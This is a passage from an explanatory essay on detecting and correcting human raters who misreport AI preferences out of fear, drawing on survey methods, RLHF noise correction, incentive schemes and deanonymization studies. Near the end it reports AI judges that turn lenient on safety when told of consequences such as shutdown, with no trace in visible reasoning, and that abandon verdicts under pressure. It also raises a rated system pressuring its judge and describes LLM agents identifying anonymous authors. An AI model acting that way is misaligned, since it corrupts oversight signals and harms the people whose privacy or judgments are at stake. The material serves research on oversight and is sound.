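Baik and Shen also applied it to the Shanghai survey. Before the purge, 63% of respondents looked like supporters and 37% like critics. Afterwards, 65% looked like supporters and only 6% like consistent critics, while 29% gave mixed answers. Many of those with mixed answers agreed that it is always right to follow the government but were critical on other questions, such as whether courts should obey it. Most of the critics seem to have become more careful about what they said. However, only 119 of the respondents were surveyed before the purge, and the researchers combined several smaller groups into these categories. The analysis also uses the same survey as Jiang and Yang, so it doesn't independently confirm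 their result.

Baik and Shen warn against using the method to label individuals. Someone with mixed answers may simply hold mixed opinions or not be paying attention. Someone with consistent answers may be hiding their views every time, so the 65% could include such people. The program's confidence is also unreliable. It misclassified 45 simulated people, and for 37 of them it put the probability of the wrong group above 99%.

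Identifying individual frightened raters is unreliable, especially if few raters are afraid. Suppose 50 of 1,000 raters falsify their ratings out of fear, and the method correctly classifies 96% of both frightened and honest raters. It flags 48 frightened raters and 38 honest ones, so 44% of those flagged are honest. If the company then dismissed the flagged raters, everyone else would have more reason to be afraid. An estimate of the group's size is more useful than a list of names, though it can also be badly wrong. In this example, the estimate would be 8.6% of raters when only 5% were falsifying.

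### Hiding the reason for a choice

In a conjoint experiment, people choose between options that differ in many ways at once. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* describes a study in which each respondent rated five pairs of immigrants with randomly varied characteristics, such as gender and country of origin. Someone who prefers men can choose a man without having to admit why, because the two people also differ in other respects. Since the characteristics vary at random, researchers can estimate how much each characteristic matters by averaging over many choices.

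Raters could choose between descriptions of two AI assistants that differ in price, speed, tone and whether they accept being switched off. A rater who wants an assistant that accepts shutdown could plausibly say she chose it for its price. If accepting shutdown makes an assistant more popular when outside researchers read the choices but not when the system reads them, raters are probably adjusting their choices to who reads them.

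It is less certain that the disguise works. Horiuchi, Markovich and Yamamoto (2022), in *Does Conjoint Analysis Mitigate Social Desirability Bias?*, compared an ordinary conjoint design with one in which the two options differed only in the sensitive characteristic, which made the reason for a choice obvious. Their findings suggest that the ordinary design reduces misreporting, but they describe this evidence as exploratory, and the results depended partly on the statistical model. The disguise also weakens with repetition, because a rater who makes 30 such choices gives the company enough data to estimate what she cares about.

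Conjoint answers are also noisy. In *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, King (2024) reports large measurement errors in data from more than a dozen surveys with 9,472 respondents. He recommends adding one question to estimate the error, such as a repeat of an earlier choice. If people choose the same option only 75% of the time and their errors are random, about 15% of answers are errors, and the measured effect of each characteristic is about 29% too small.

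Implicit association tests don't ask for an opinion, so in principle a participant doesn't have to admit anything. She sorts words and pictures as fast as possible using two keys. If she is faster when the system's logo shares a key with words like "danger" than when it shares one with words like "safety", researchers count this as an association between the system and danger.

But the same person often gets different scores on different days, and scores predict behaviour only weakly. Psychologists also disagree about whether the tests measure people's own attitudes or just associations they picked up from their culture. Someone who has watched many films about robot uprisings might associate AI with danger without being afraid of the system she rates. Even a perfect test would show only whether she was afraid, not whether fear had changed any of her ratings. The researchers who ran the 2020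 list experiments in China also caution that, where the state monitors the internet, implicit tests offer less anonymity than lists.

### The perfectly consistent rater

Consistency checks need fewer resources, and researchers have tried them on real ratings of AI. The idea is that someone with a genuine preference should give similar answers when a question is repeated, reworded or shown with its options in a different order. Their answers to related questions should also be consistent with each other.

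Ghafouri and colleagues searched two public data sets for people who had rated nearly the same thing more than once. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' answers, and in PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful various requests were, both on scales of up to 100 points. Scores for similar items differed by at least 15 points in 20% of pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 for harm, and a reworded version at 0.

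In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave requests harm scores that averaged 13 points higher than those from the less consistent half. This explains why removing the most inconsistent raters flipped 18.6% of majority verdicts. Age, politics and other personal characteristics explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a company could not easily screen for it when hiring. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters produces a better reward model.

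They also note that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every consistency check, even if the developer meant something else. A frightened rater who always chooses what she thinks the system wants can pass too, and her answers may be more consistent than those of an honest rater who finds the question difficult.

Removing inconsistent raters can give frightened raters more influence. Suppose 100 raters judge the shutdown case. Sixty honestly choose A, 20 honestly choose B, and 20 prefer A but always choose B out of fear. A wins by 60 votes to 40. A consistency check then removes half of the honest raters on each side because their answers changed when the wording did. That leaves 30 votes for A and 30 for B, 20 of them from frightened raters. The frightened raters' share of the votes has risen from 20% to 33%, and A has lost its majority. The developer may think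 the data have improved because all the remaining raters are consistent.

These numbers are invented, and nobody has tested how frightened raters do on consistency checks. Fear might also make some raters less consistent. A rater who is nervous only after reading an alarming story would choose A one week and B the next, and the check might remove her.

A check designed for fear would have raters repeat a comparison for a different audience. A rater might first judge the shutdown pair in her usual workspace and, weeks later, judge a reworded version for an outside body that doesn't record names. That body needs only the totals to compare the two sets of answers. If 42% choose A the first time and 70% the second, fear or politeness is probably affecting the ratings, even if every rater passes the usual checks. Raters who remember their first answer may repeat it to avoid looking inconsistent,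 so some raters should see the two versions in the opposite order.

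## Do the methods still work when the system can read the data?

When researchers ask Russians about Putin, respondents have to trust the researchers, but the government doesn't run the interview. An AI system can be much closer to its raters. Users press thumbs down in the system's own chat window. A company may have the system summarise raters' comments or filter out spam, and it may train later versions on the ratings. List experiments and randomised response hide only a single answer, so they can't protect a rater whose view someone can work out from other data.

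Nobody appears to have tried either method where the rated system could read the answers, so the account of leaks below is inference. But the evidence on identifying people from their writing comes from experiments with language models.

### Where a view can leak

Suppose the rater in the shutdown case enters a count of 3 for the five-pair list on a form that the system helps to run. The form may also record that she first entered 2, scrolled back to the shutdown pair and changed the count to 3. The count alone would have protected her, but the correction suggests that she voted for A.

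A random flip has a similar weakness if the spinner is on the screen, because the software that draws it has access to the result. A coin on the rater's desk avoids this. But if she then has to explain in a comment box why she chose B, and she recorded B only because of the coin, she has to invent a reason or reveal that she followed the coin. A developer who uses random flips should leave out the comment box.

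Her account also links her answer to everything else the company knows about her. Suppose she chats with the system in her free time, and a model that reads those conversations estimates a 95% chance that she prefers A, which is odds of 19 to 1. Her answer is then recorded as B under a design that flips a quarter of answers. That record can change the odds by a factor of 3 at most, so they fall to about 6 to 1. The model can still estimate an 86% chance that she prefers A, even though the mathematical guarantee has held.

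Stored records can leak years later. If a rater flips her own coin to decide whether to alter her answer, the recorded answer stays ambiguous however long the company keeps it. A list count also stays ambiguous, unless someone finds a second count from the same rater. If the company's software flips the coin for her, her true answer may remain in a log or a backup. Written comments are the greatest risk, because nobody knows what a future model will be able to infer from them.

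A successor system could learn about a rater by training on the records or by searching them. Training on randomly flipped labels is fairly safe for the individual. The successor may learn that about 70% of raters prefer A, but neither training nor any other calculation on her one flipped label can reveal more about her than that label does. If the successor also gets her comments or conversations, neither the list method nor random flipping protects her.

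### Identifying people from what they write

Removing names from text protects people less than it used to. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They summarised each person's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and asked an AI agent with web search to work out who the person was. The agent correctly identified 226 of them (67%), misidentified 25, and gave no name for nearly all the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

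One of their tests used interviews in which an AI had asked 125 scientists how they used AI in their research. Anthropic had published the transcripts after removing some details to protect the participants. The agent tried to identify the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, and appeared to get nine right and two wrong. The researchers checked these matches by hand but could not be certain of them.

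Most raters would be harder to identify than the people these methods have been tested on. Scientists describe projects they have also published, and people who link their forum account to LinkedIn aren't trying to stay anonymous. But a company that wants to know who wrote a comment only has to search its own list of raters, and matching works better on a shorter list. In another test, Lermen and colleagues matched LinkedIn profiles to forum accounts. When they set the method so that 90% of its guesses were right, it found 55% of the matches among 89,000 accounts and 68% among 1,000.

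Choices can identify a person even without text. Earlier researchers linked anonymous Netflix ratings to named public profiles using a handful of films. Lermen and colleagues tried something similar with people who discussed films in two Reddit communities. At the same 90% setting, they matched 3% of those who had mentioned one film in both communities and 48% of those who had mentioned at least ten. A rater who judges many of the same pairs under two codes creates the same kind of overlap, although a choice between two answers carries less information than a film review.

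Someone looking for critics of the system may not need their names. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) distinguishes identifying an author from profiling one, which means inferring characteristics such as demographic traits from a text. In Lermen and colleagues' method, a model first profiles a person by reading their posts and listing their likely background, career and interests. They measured success by how many people were identified, not by whether the inferred traits were correct. A rater's view of shutdown may be easier to infer than her name, because she might have stated it in a conversation.

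### Are people franker with a machine?

A system's ability to read the answers would matter less if people were more open with machines than with each other, and some people say they are. In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), 31 of 66 people said they had felt less pressure with an AI interviewer than they would have with a human researcher. *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) asked about personal finances, crime and violence, and most people who answered a follow-up survey were at least as comfortable discussing these with an AI as with a human. But nobody in the first round and only six people in the second said they were *more* comfortable with the AI.

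Both results describe how people felt, not whether they told the truth. Experiments on what people disclose are small, and not all of them found that people disclose more to machines. *Comparing Self-Disclosure Themes and Semantics* (2025) describes three laboratory experiments, with 26, 27 and 61 participants, in which a human, a robot and a voice assistant asked personal questions. *Do We Talk to Robots Like Therapists, and Do They Respond Accordingly?* (2025) reports that comparisons of this kind found no significant difference in the topics people chose to talk about. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* reports an experiment in which 22 adults talked to the same chatbot twice and disclosed more when they thought it was a human research assistant.

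*When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026) suggests that some people open up to a bot more because they seem to feel that nobody is watching or judging them than because of how it words things. Some participants also made less effort and gave shallower answers. If that feeling is why people open up, the advantage should disappear when they fear the machine itself. A man may tell a chatbot about his debts because it won't gossip to his neighbours, and still not tell it that he thinks its operators should be free to switch it off.

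People change their answers when they expect an AI to judge them. In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) asked 513 people to imagine applying to a college, and told some that an AI would assess them and others that a person would. On a seven-point scale, those expecting an AI described their approach to tasks as more analytical (6.0 against 5.6) and less intuitive (4.2 against 4.8). They also believed that the AI valued analysis more than a person would, which accounted for part of the difference. Freelancers applying for a real job showed a similar difference, though the researchers could not guarantee random assignment.

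This is the best evidence from AI settings that people adapt to what they think an AI reader will favor. But these applicants were describing themselves to win something rather than judging the AI, and the changes in their self-descriptions were modest.

In an older experiment, a computer's power over people had less effect than a person's. Aharoni and Fridlund (2007), in *Social reactions toward people vs. computers*, gave 40 students a mock job interview with the same distorted recorded voice, telling some that it was a person and others that it was a computer. Students who thought it was a person smiled more and filled more silences, which the researchers interpreted as attempts to please. The two groups rated the interviewer similarly, although the experiment was too small to rule out a difference. Students who were told they had got the job found the interviewer more likeable, whether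 they thought it was a person or a computer.

Nass and colleagues' experiment, in which a computer asked people to rate its performance, comes closer to a chatbot user's situation. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* reports a more direct replication than the earlier attempt with robots, and it found no extra politeness toward the computer that asked. (CASA stands for "computers are social actors".) *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that the extra politeness will still occur with chatbots, because they are newer and give stronger social cues than a desktop computer. Nobody seems to have run the original experiment with a modern chatbot.

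Anthropic (2025) used an AI tool called Anthropic Interviewer to ask 1,250 professionals about working with AI. For a larger study, Anthropic's *What 81,000 people*, Claude helped to analyse the answers, and the company removed identifying details before a small team of researchers analysed them. That step protects participants from the staff, but it would not reassure someone worried about Claude. These projects show that many people will talk to an AI about AI. To find out whether they soften their criticism, a researcher would have to randomly assign some of them to a human interviewer or a paper form.

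### Keeping the system away from the ratings

The simplest way to keep ratings away from the system is to collect them on paper. The custodian, an outside body that collects the ratings, prints the pairs of answers, and the rater ticks boxes and drops the form in a ballot box. An unconnected laptop is quicker and protects the ratings about as well. With either method, raters can judge only answers that the system wrote earlier, so neither suits ratings of live conversations. Copying errors are a minor problem. If a typist got 1% of the forms wrong at random, a 70% majority for answer A would become 69.6%. But if the custodian uses the rated system to scan the forms or translate comments, the system can read what the raters wrote. That could easily happen, since developers already use their own models for such work.

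The custodian can also stop giving raters permanent codes, but this makes quality control harder. Suppose a rater gets a new code for every 20 comparisons, and four of the 20 are checks with an obvious winner. Someone clicking at random passes all four checks one time in 16. With a permanent code, the same person would face 40 checks in 200 comparisons and almost certainly fail at least one. Without permanent codes, the developer also can't estimate how strongly fear affects each rater, or use a method like Zhang and colleagues', which requires knowing which labels came from the same person.

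Connecting records without an automatic link also loses data. In *AI Conversational Interviewing*, Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026) had people in Germany copy an ID number by hand so that the researchers could match each AI interview with a survey. They excluded about a quarter of the respondents because they could not match their records. They recommend linking records automatically, which is sensible for a survey on migration policy, but a nervous rater would want to avoid such a link.

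An ordinary reward model can be trained on totals alone, because it doesn't need to know who chose what. If seven of ten raters choose A over B, the Bradley–Terry fit is the same whether the developer sees the ten separate choices or only the total. But a total from one rater is simply her answer, so each pair needs several raters. If 1% of 160,000 comparisons were sensitive, collecting ten judgments on each of those 1,600 would cost about $16,000 at a dollar per judgment, compared with $1,600 for one judgment each.

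Totals can still reveal individual votes when everyone in a group agrees. If 70% of raters prefer A, everyone in a group of ten will choose it about 3% of the time, and everyone in a group of three about 34% of the time. When that happens, anyone who knows who was in the group also knows how each member voted. The custodian could add a small random number to each total before releasing it. This is the central model of label differential privacy, and it reassures raters much more when an independent body, rather than the company, holds the true labels and later destroys them.

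Using an independent custodian costs money and takes time, and it prevents the developer from asking raters what they meant. The custodian also has to pay the raters, because payroll records could otherwise show the developer who worked on which task. If the developer pays the custodian and can replace it, raters may wonder how independent it is.

### A promise that raters can believe

Telling people that a survey is independent doesn't always convince them. Interviewers for Afrobarometer, a research network that surveys people across Africa, say they come from an independent organisation and don't represent the government. At the end of the interview, they ask people who they think sent them. In the sixth round of surveys, 38% thought it was the government, 48% believed the survey was independent and 13% didn't know.

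*The autocratic trust bias* (Tannenberg, 2017) used more than 140,000 responses from 36 countries to compare people who suspected the government was behind the survey with those who didn't. In Guinea in 2013, 56% of those who suspected the government said they trusted the president "a lot", compared with 31% of those who didn't. In Ghana, which is much more democratic, the gap was 4 points. Across countries, the same pattern appeared on questions about the ruling party, corruption and the direction of the country, but in most survey rounds it didn't appear for trust in neighbours or relatives. *The autocratic bias* (Tannenberg, 2022) extended the analysis to more than 228,000 people in 37 countries.

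Suspicion alone seems to have little effect on people's answers. Almost the same share of people suspected the government in democratic Cape Verde as in autocratic Sudan. This fits the inequality for when a rater falsifies, since being seen matters only if someone might act on what they see. In Kenya in 2003 and 2005, people who suspected the government were no more likely than others to say they trusted the president a lot. After the political violence of 2007 and 2008, they were 12 percentage points more likely to say so.

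The evidence has exceptions. In Sudan, people who suspected that the government ran the survey were *less* likely to report high trust in the president. These beliefs also weren't randomly assigned, and government supporters might be more inclined to assume that the government runs surveys. Calvo, Razafindrakoto and Roubaud (2019), in *'Fear of the State' in governance surveys?*, examined more than 20 questions in eight African countries and found no systematic bias once they compared similar people. They also compared Afrobarometer's results with surveys by national statistics offices and found that people did not consistently give the government's interviewers more favorable answers.

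That is encouraging for developers because it suggests that even an organisation close to the party people might fear can get honest answers. But Calvo and colleagues caution that their result applies only to surveys with safeguards like those of the statistics offices, which included special interviewer training and independent steering committees. The result therefore doesn't extend to a company that only adds a line about privacy to its rating form.

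If some raters don't believe their answers are protected, the developer would underestimate the effect of fear. Suppose the developer sets up a perfectly secure custodian, but 38% of raters don't believe in it and misreport at the old rate of 40%. The share choosing A rises from 42% to 59%, not to the true 70%. The developer would measure an effect of 17 points when the real one is 28, and might conclude that the other 11 points reflected sincere preferences.

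Raters are more likely to believe in protection they can check for themselves. A rater can see that a laptop is offline or that her ballot has no number on it, but she can't watch a company delete a file. However, convincing privacy measures that secretly kept a log would be worse than no protection, because they would lead frightened people to reveal opinions they would otherwise hide.

Asking raters who they think will see their answers, as Afrobarometer does, would show how many doubted the promise, if they felt able to answer honestly. Asking them directly whether they are afraid is less useful. Tannenberg cites a study of Ethiopia in which people who thought the state had ordered the survey were *less* likely to say they feared speaking their minds about politics.

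## Can training correct for fear once it has been measured?

In the earlier audit example, 42% of raters reported preferring answer A, while the list experiment estimated the true share at 70%, give or take 9 points. That implies a misreporting rate of about 40%, with a range of 31% to 47%. A developer with these figures could correct the training, collect ratings from other people, pay raters to be honest, or replace the raters with AI models. Researchers have studied all of these remedies for careless raters or raters who want influence, but no one has tested them on raters who fear the system.

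### Correcting errors that go one way

The correction for random flips assumed that both answers were equally likely to change. With fear, a rater who prefers A records B 40% of the time, while a rater who prefers B always records B. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) shows that a developer who knows such error rates can reverse them inside the training loss, so that the loss on the faulty labels equals, on average, the loss on the true ones. With a misreporting rate of m, the corrected loss for each record is:

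recorded A: loss(A) / (1 − m) − loss(B) × m / (1 − m)

recorded B: loss(B)

If fear makes raters record B in 40% of the cases where they prefer A, each recorded A counts as 1.67 votes for A and minus 0.67 votes for B. Suppose 100 records contain 42 for A and 58 for B. The 42 for A become 70 votes for A and cancel 28 of the 58 votes for B, which leaves 30.

The developer can also leave the labels alone and change what the model tries to predict. This method, which *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (2026) describes as the more stable and more widely used, fits the records with:

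P(recorded A) = (1 − m) × P(A preferred)

Since 0.6 × 70% is 42%, the reward model learns that A leads by 0.85 instead of trailing by 0.32. Both methods need an accurate value of m.

In the shutdown case, a rough estimate of the misreporting rate is good enough. The list's margin of error puts A's lead in reward between about 0.45 and 1.32, and A wins as long as the misreporting rate is above 16%. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training improves a system if the reward model ranks all the answers correctly, even if the gaps between their scores are wrong. A cautious developer could apply half the correction, using a rate of 20%, and A would still win with 52.5%.

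Nishimori and colleagues also propose symmetric losses, which need no estimate of m. In a symmetric loss, the penalties for favouring each of the two answers always add up to the same number. They prove that errors then don't change which reward model comes out best, even if the errors are more common in one direction. But they assume that the error rate depends only on the label, and fear depends on what the answers say. If 42% of records favour A whichever answer the form shows first, a symmetric loss still favours B, because it follows the recorded majority.

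### Applying the rate to other questions

For the shutdown question, the correction only returns the 70% that the developer put into it. It saves work only if the same rate applies to comparisons that weren't tested with a list experiment.

Suppose 48% of raters choose the answer in which the coding assistant admits that it deleted a user's files by mistake. If the developer assumes that fear stopped 40% of the raters who preferred this answer from choosing it, the corrected share is 80%. If no one was afraid to choose it, 48% was correct, and the correction has turned a minority into a large majority. The developer can tell from the arithmetic that the correction is too large only when the recorded share is above 60%, because the corrected share then exceeds 100%.

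*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) assumes that the error rate differs by item. This is more realistic for errors caused by fear, but the rates are hard to estimate. Wu argues that systematic errors are hard to fix with the usual corrections, which assume that mistakes are independent and equally likely everywhere.

Even the assumption that fear is equally strong on two questions is ambiguous. It could mean that the same share of people misreport on both, or that fear shifts the log-odds by the same amount, which was 1.17 in the shutdown case. Suppose 28% of raters record A on another question. The corrected share is 47% under the first reading and 56% under the second. Most raters therefore prefer A only under the second reading, and the recorded votes aren't enough to determine which reading is correct.

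A developer could sort sensitive comparisons into groups, such as shutdown, criticism of the company and admissions of error, and run list experiments on several questions in each. The developer could reasonably use the average misreporting rate for the rest of a group if the measured rates were similar, but not if they ranged from 10% to 60%.

### Asking people with less to fear

Instead of correcting the ratings, a developer could rely on people with little to lose, such as retired people who don't use the system and have no contract with its owner. Those people may hold different values. Suppose 80% of them choose A, while 70% of the regular raters privately prefer A and only 42% report it. A developer who attributes the whole gap between 80% and 42% to fear would estimate that 47.5% of the regular raters who prefer A misreport, when the true figure is 40%. Some people avoid AI systems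 because they dislike machines making decisions, which is also a reason to choose A, so the bias could be larger.

The safer approach is to protect a random selection of the regular raters, whose values should match those of their colleagues. Checking that the two groups agree about recipes wouldn't help much, since people who agree about recipes can still disagree about autonomy.

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, suggest choosing raters with the methods used to select representative citizens' assemblies. Such a panel would reflect the public's fears as well as its values, so its members would still need protection.

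Another option is to keep all the raters and give less weight to those most exposed to the system. Suppose half the raters use it daily and half use it lightly, and 35% of the daily users and 63% of the light users choose A. With equal weights, A gets 49%. If each light user counts three times as much, A gets 56% and wins. This is an improvement if the daily users were afraid, but a mistake if experience had taught them to trust the system. It also reduces the influence of the people whose lives the system affects most. To measure exposure, the company would have to record how much each rater uses or needs the system, which might alarm nervous raters.

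A developer could also stop asking raters to make sensitive comparisons and write rules for them instead, such as one requiring the system to accept its operators' decision to switch it off. In constitutional AI, people write such rules and a language model judges which of two answers fits them better. Raters then have no ratings to falsify on that subject, and if the developer publishes the rule, anyone can object to it.

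But whoever writes the rules then makes the decision. Company staff may not fear the system, but they have reason to please their employer and sell its product. Conitzer and colleagues note that the developers of constitutional AI chose their first principles "in a fairly ad-hoc way" for research purposes. If the company asks the public to write the rules instead, those people may also be afraid to say what they think.

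Conitzer and colleagues describe a compromise in which raters judge how well each answer satisfies each of several principles. A rater could then say that answer A respects human control more than answer B, without saying whether she thinks that is good. This might feel safer than choosing A, though someone would still have to decide how much human control matters.

### Raters who want to steer the system

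Some raters might misreport their preferences to make the trained system behave more as they would like. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies such raters. A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting in this way.

One of their examples has two raters. In everyday terms, the first might care only about brevity and the second only about warmth. One answer scores 0.5 on both qualities, and another scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on warmth. If both raters are honest, the first answer wins with a total of 1 against 0.75. If the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes brevity, the first answer's total falls to 0.5 and the second answer wins. Her own benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the other rater's falls from 0.5 to 0.

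Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, in the worst case, one such rater can make the result of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad. They also prove that, with k raters, the worst-case benefit to the group under any strategyproof method is at most 1/k of what the best system would provide. The proof uses a classic result in voting theory that, roughly, a voting rule nobody can manipulate must either follow one fixed voter's preferences or only ever choose between two fixed options.

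Their remedy gives up a little protection against lying. It estimates what each rater values, takes the median for each quality, and chooses the behaviour that does best under the least favourable values consistent with the data. Raters can gain less by lying as each of them judges more comparisons. The proof assumes, among other things, that the system can vary each quality independently of the others. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) adds that raters have little room to manipulate even ordinary RLHF when they are decisive on every question the deployed system will face.

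These results don't carry over to fear, because a frightened rater wants a record that won't harm her, and voting for B gives her that even if her vote has no effect on the system. Taking the median can't help when most of the ratings are false. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which three raters would honestly score an answer 3, 6 and 6. If the first rater enters 0 to lower the score, the average falls from 5 to 4 but the median stays at 6. But if the other two are afraid and enter 9, the median rises to 9.

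The method wouldn't change the lonely user's vote either. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' model, raters are honest if they report how they want the system to behave, and he does want his companion to stay as it is. The method also requires a record of which labels came from the same rater, and a custodian might want to delete that record to protect the rater.

### Paying for honesty

*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) aims to make honesty the best way for a worker to gain influence or payment over time. To make a frightened rater honest, that reward would have to outweigh the punishment she expects for an honest rating.

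The Bayesian truth serum, introduced by Drazen Prelec in 2004, can reward honesty without anyone knowing the true answer. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer (Weaver and Prelec, 2013, *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*). An answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual frequency to the geometric mean of its predicted frequencies, so answers that are more common than people predicted score well.

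This rewards honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Suppose raters who prefer A expect 75% of their colleagues to choose it, while raters who prefer B expect 55%. A rater who prefers A expects the lower predictions from those who prefer B to bring the average prediction down to about 69%. She expects A to score ln(0.75/0.69), or about 0.08, and B to score about −0.15. By the same reasoning, a rater who prefers B expects B to score better.

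The developer has to decide how much money a point is worth. In an earlier example, a rater who saw a one in ten thousand chance of losing a $20,000 job faced an expected cost of $2 for each honest click. Choosing A gains her a little over 0.2 points, so a point would have to be worth about $9 to offset that cost, leaving aside any value she places on honesty itself. If she thought the chance was one in a thousand, a point would have to be worth about $90.

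Weaver and Prelec tested the method against a much smaller temptation. They asked 133 people which of 72 names and terms they recognised, 24 of which were invented. Some participants knew that the third with the best truth-serum scores would receive $25 each. For the others, the $25 went to a random third. Some people in each group also earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise. Those paid by score claimed to recognise fewer of the invented items, even when they could also earn the 10 cents. But claiming to recognise every invented item would have earned only $2.40, and nobody faced punishment for telling the truth.

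Some fears may be too great for any payment to offset. In *Buying Private Data without Verification*, Ghosh, Ligett and colleagues (2014) analysed payments to people who care about their privacy. If there is no limit to how much exposure could harm someone, no finite payment will get everyone to take part and answer truthfully. A rater who fears what a much more powerful successor to the system might do to her could be in that position.

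A rater's payment can also reveal her answer. If her bonus depends on whether she agreed with a particular colleague, anyone who knows the bonus and the colleague's answer can work out hers. Ghosh and colleagues avoid this by basing payments on totals with random noise added. But they assume the organisation running the survey is trustworthy and keeps each person's payment confidential. A rater who fears the company can't assume this unless an outside custodian handles the payments.

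Peer prediction pays people according to how their answers relate to other people's. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) adapts it to the comparisons used in RLHF. Suppose a third answer, C, refuses to discuss being switched off. One rater compares A with B, a second compares C with B, and a third compares C with A. If the first rater chooses A, she earns a bonus if the second prefers C to B and pays a penalty if the third prefers C to A. Her preference for A over B suggests that B is weak and A is strong, so she should expect a net gain. If all three honestly rank A first, C second and B last, she earns 2 units.

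If her colleagues are afraid, the incentive reverses. Suppose they think the system likes B best, then C, then A, and they vote accordingly. The first rater then loses 2 units by choosing A and gains 2 by choosing B, so the scheme would reward her for joining in the falsification.

Chen and colleagues prove that when all raters use the same strategy, honesty pays the most, but they assume that raters care only about payment. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) notes, as a general weakness of peer prediction, that uninformative answers can sometimes pay as well as honest ones if everyone gives them.

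### AI judges

Replacing frightened human raters with AI judges, which don't depend on a wage, may not keep pressure from affecting the ratings. Two studies from 2026 found that pressure also changes AI judges' verdicts, though neither measured fear.

Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, had three language models label 1,520 answers as safe or unsafe. Each model judged every answer four times, with different instructions each time. The first instructions described the judge only as a helpful assistant. The other three versions added that low-scoring models would be retrained, that low-scoring models would be permanently shut down, or that high-scoring models would reach millions of users. These consequences applied to the model that had supposedly written the answer, not to the judge.

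The judges became more lenient overall. The largest drop Gupta and colleagues highlight was for DeepSeek-R1-32B, which labelled 33.1% of subtly harmful or misleading answers unsafe with the basic instructions and 23.3% when told that high scores meant wide release. The researchers had expected that promise to make the judges stricter.

The typical effect was small. Two of the three sets of test questions concerned safety. For these, the share of answers labelled unsafe fell in 46 of the 72 combinations of judge, answer type and added message, rose in 16 and didn't change in 10. Gupta and colleagues report average falls of 2.2 to 3.5 points for each judge and message, but their detailed results for these two sets average to falls of only 0.3 to 2.6 points.

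None of the judges faced a threat, and the promise of wide release had much the same effect as the threat of shutdown. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the judges may have learned to avoid conflict. The extra text itself might also have changed the verdicts, a possibility the study can't rule out because it didn't test an equally long message about something harmless. A keyword search found no mention of the consequences in DeepSeek-R1-32B's visible reasoning, so reading that reasoning would not have exposed the change.

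Wu tested how AI judges respond to social pressure. Fifteen models each compared 200 pairs of answers and explained their choices. Wu then told them that the answer they had rejected was much better and that they should reconsider. The median rate of giving way was 91.4% across thirteen models, excluding two affected by a coding error.

In a calmer test, Wu thanked the models for choosing the answer they had rejected. Nine of the fifteen accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, so many of the models that gave way under pressure could identify their original choice. Some relied heavily on having their own reasons in the conversation. When it included only DeepSeek-R1's choice, without the explanation, the model accepted the false claim 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%.

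Wu's experiment measured compliance with someone else's opinion. The message contained no threat, and changing an answer when somebody disagrees can be flattery, deference or a sincere change of mind. Both studies also used models much weaker than the strongest ones of late 2026, which may behave differently.

The results still matter to a developer who wants to replace raters with a judge. A judge that becomes lenient when it reads about shutdown is a poor choice for the shutdown question. A rated system might also learn to pressure the judge through its answers, though neither study tested this. Even a judge that resisted all pressure would have to learn people's preferences from some source, and if it learned them from frightened raters, it could reproduce their false votes.

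### The power to correct people

Conitzer and colleagues raise a more basic objection to correcting human feedback. They ask whether the "true" values behind people's answers exist, whether correcting the answers might discard useful information, and whether someone could use corrections to remove inconvenient feedback.

A developer can easily abuse the formula by choosing a misreporting rate that gives the result it wants. If 42% of recorded votes are for A, rates between zero and 58% can produce any result from 42% to 100%. A developer could also use the formula to overturn an honest majority. Suppose 70% of raters honestly choose A, but the company would rather sell B, a system that argues for its own autonomy. Claiming to protect its raters, the company could say that they wrongly believed it wanted an obedient product, and that 45% of those who preferred B had voted for A out of fear.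 The formula would then raise B's share from 30% to 55%.

The developer can partly answer the question about true values by running an experiment to approximate raters' private preferences. If raters still choose B under protection they believe in, the developer has no good reason to count their votes as votes for A. The experiment doesn't help with raters whose fear has become a habit, but the developer shouldn't assume that everyone who disagrees with it has that habit.

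Publishing the raw and corrected results side by side would make abuse easier to spot. For example, the developer could report that 42% of raters chose A and that the corrected figure is 70%, with a range of 61% to 79%. It could also train one system on each set of results and show how their answers differ. An outside body could run the audit and publish the formula before anyone sees the votes, so that the developer can't choose a convenient rate afterwards.

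A stricter rule would let a correction trigger a new vote but not decide the outcome. If the corrected majority differed from the recorded one, the custodian would put the question to other raters under stronger protection and count their votes without correction. With 500 raters, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points, and at a dollar per judgment the vote would cost $500 plus the expense of the protection. The company would then have to convince raters that they could answer freely, rather than decide for them what they had meant.
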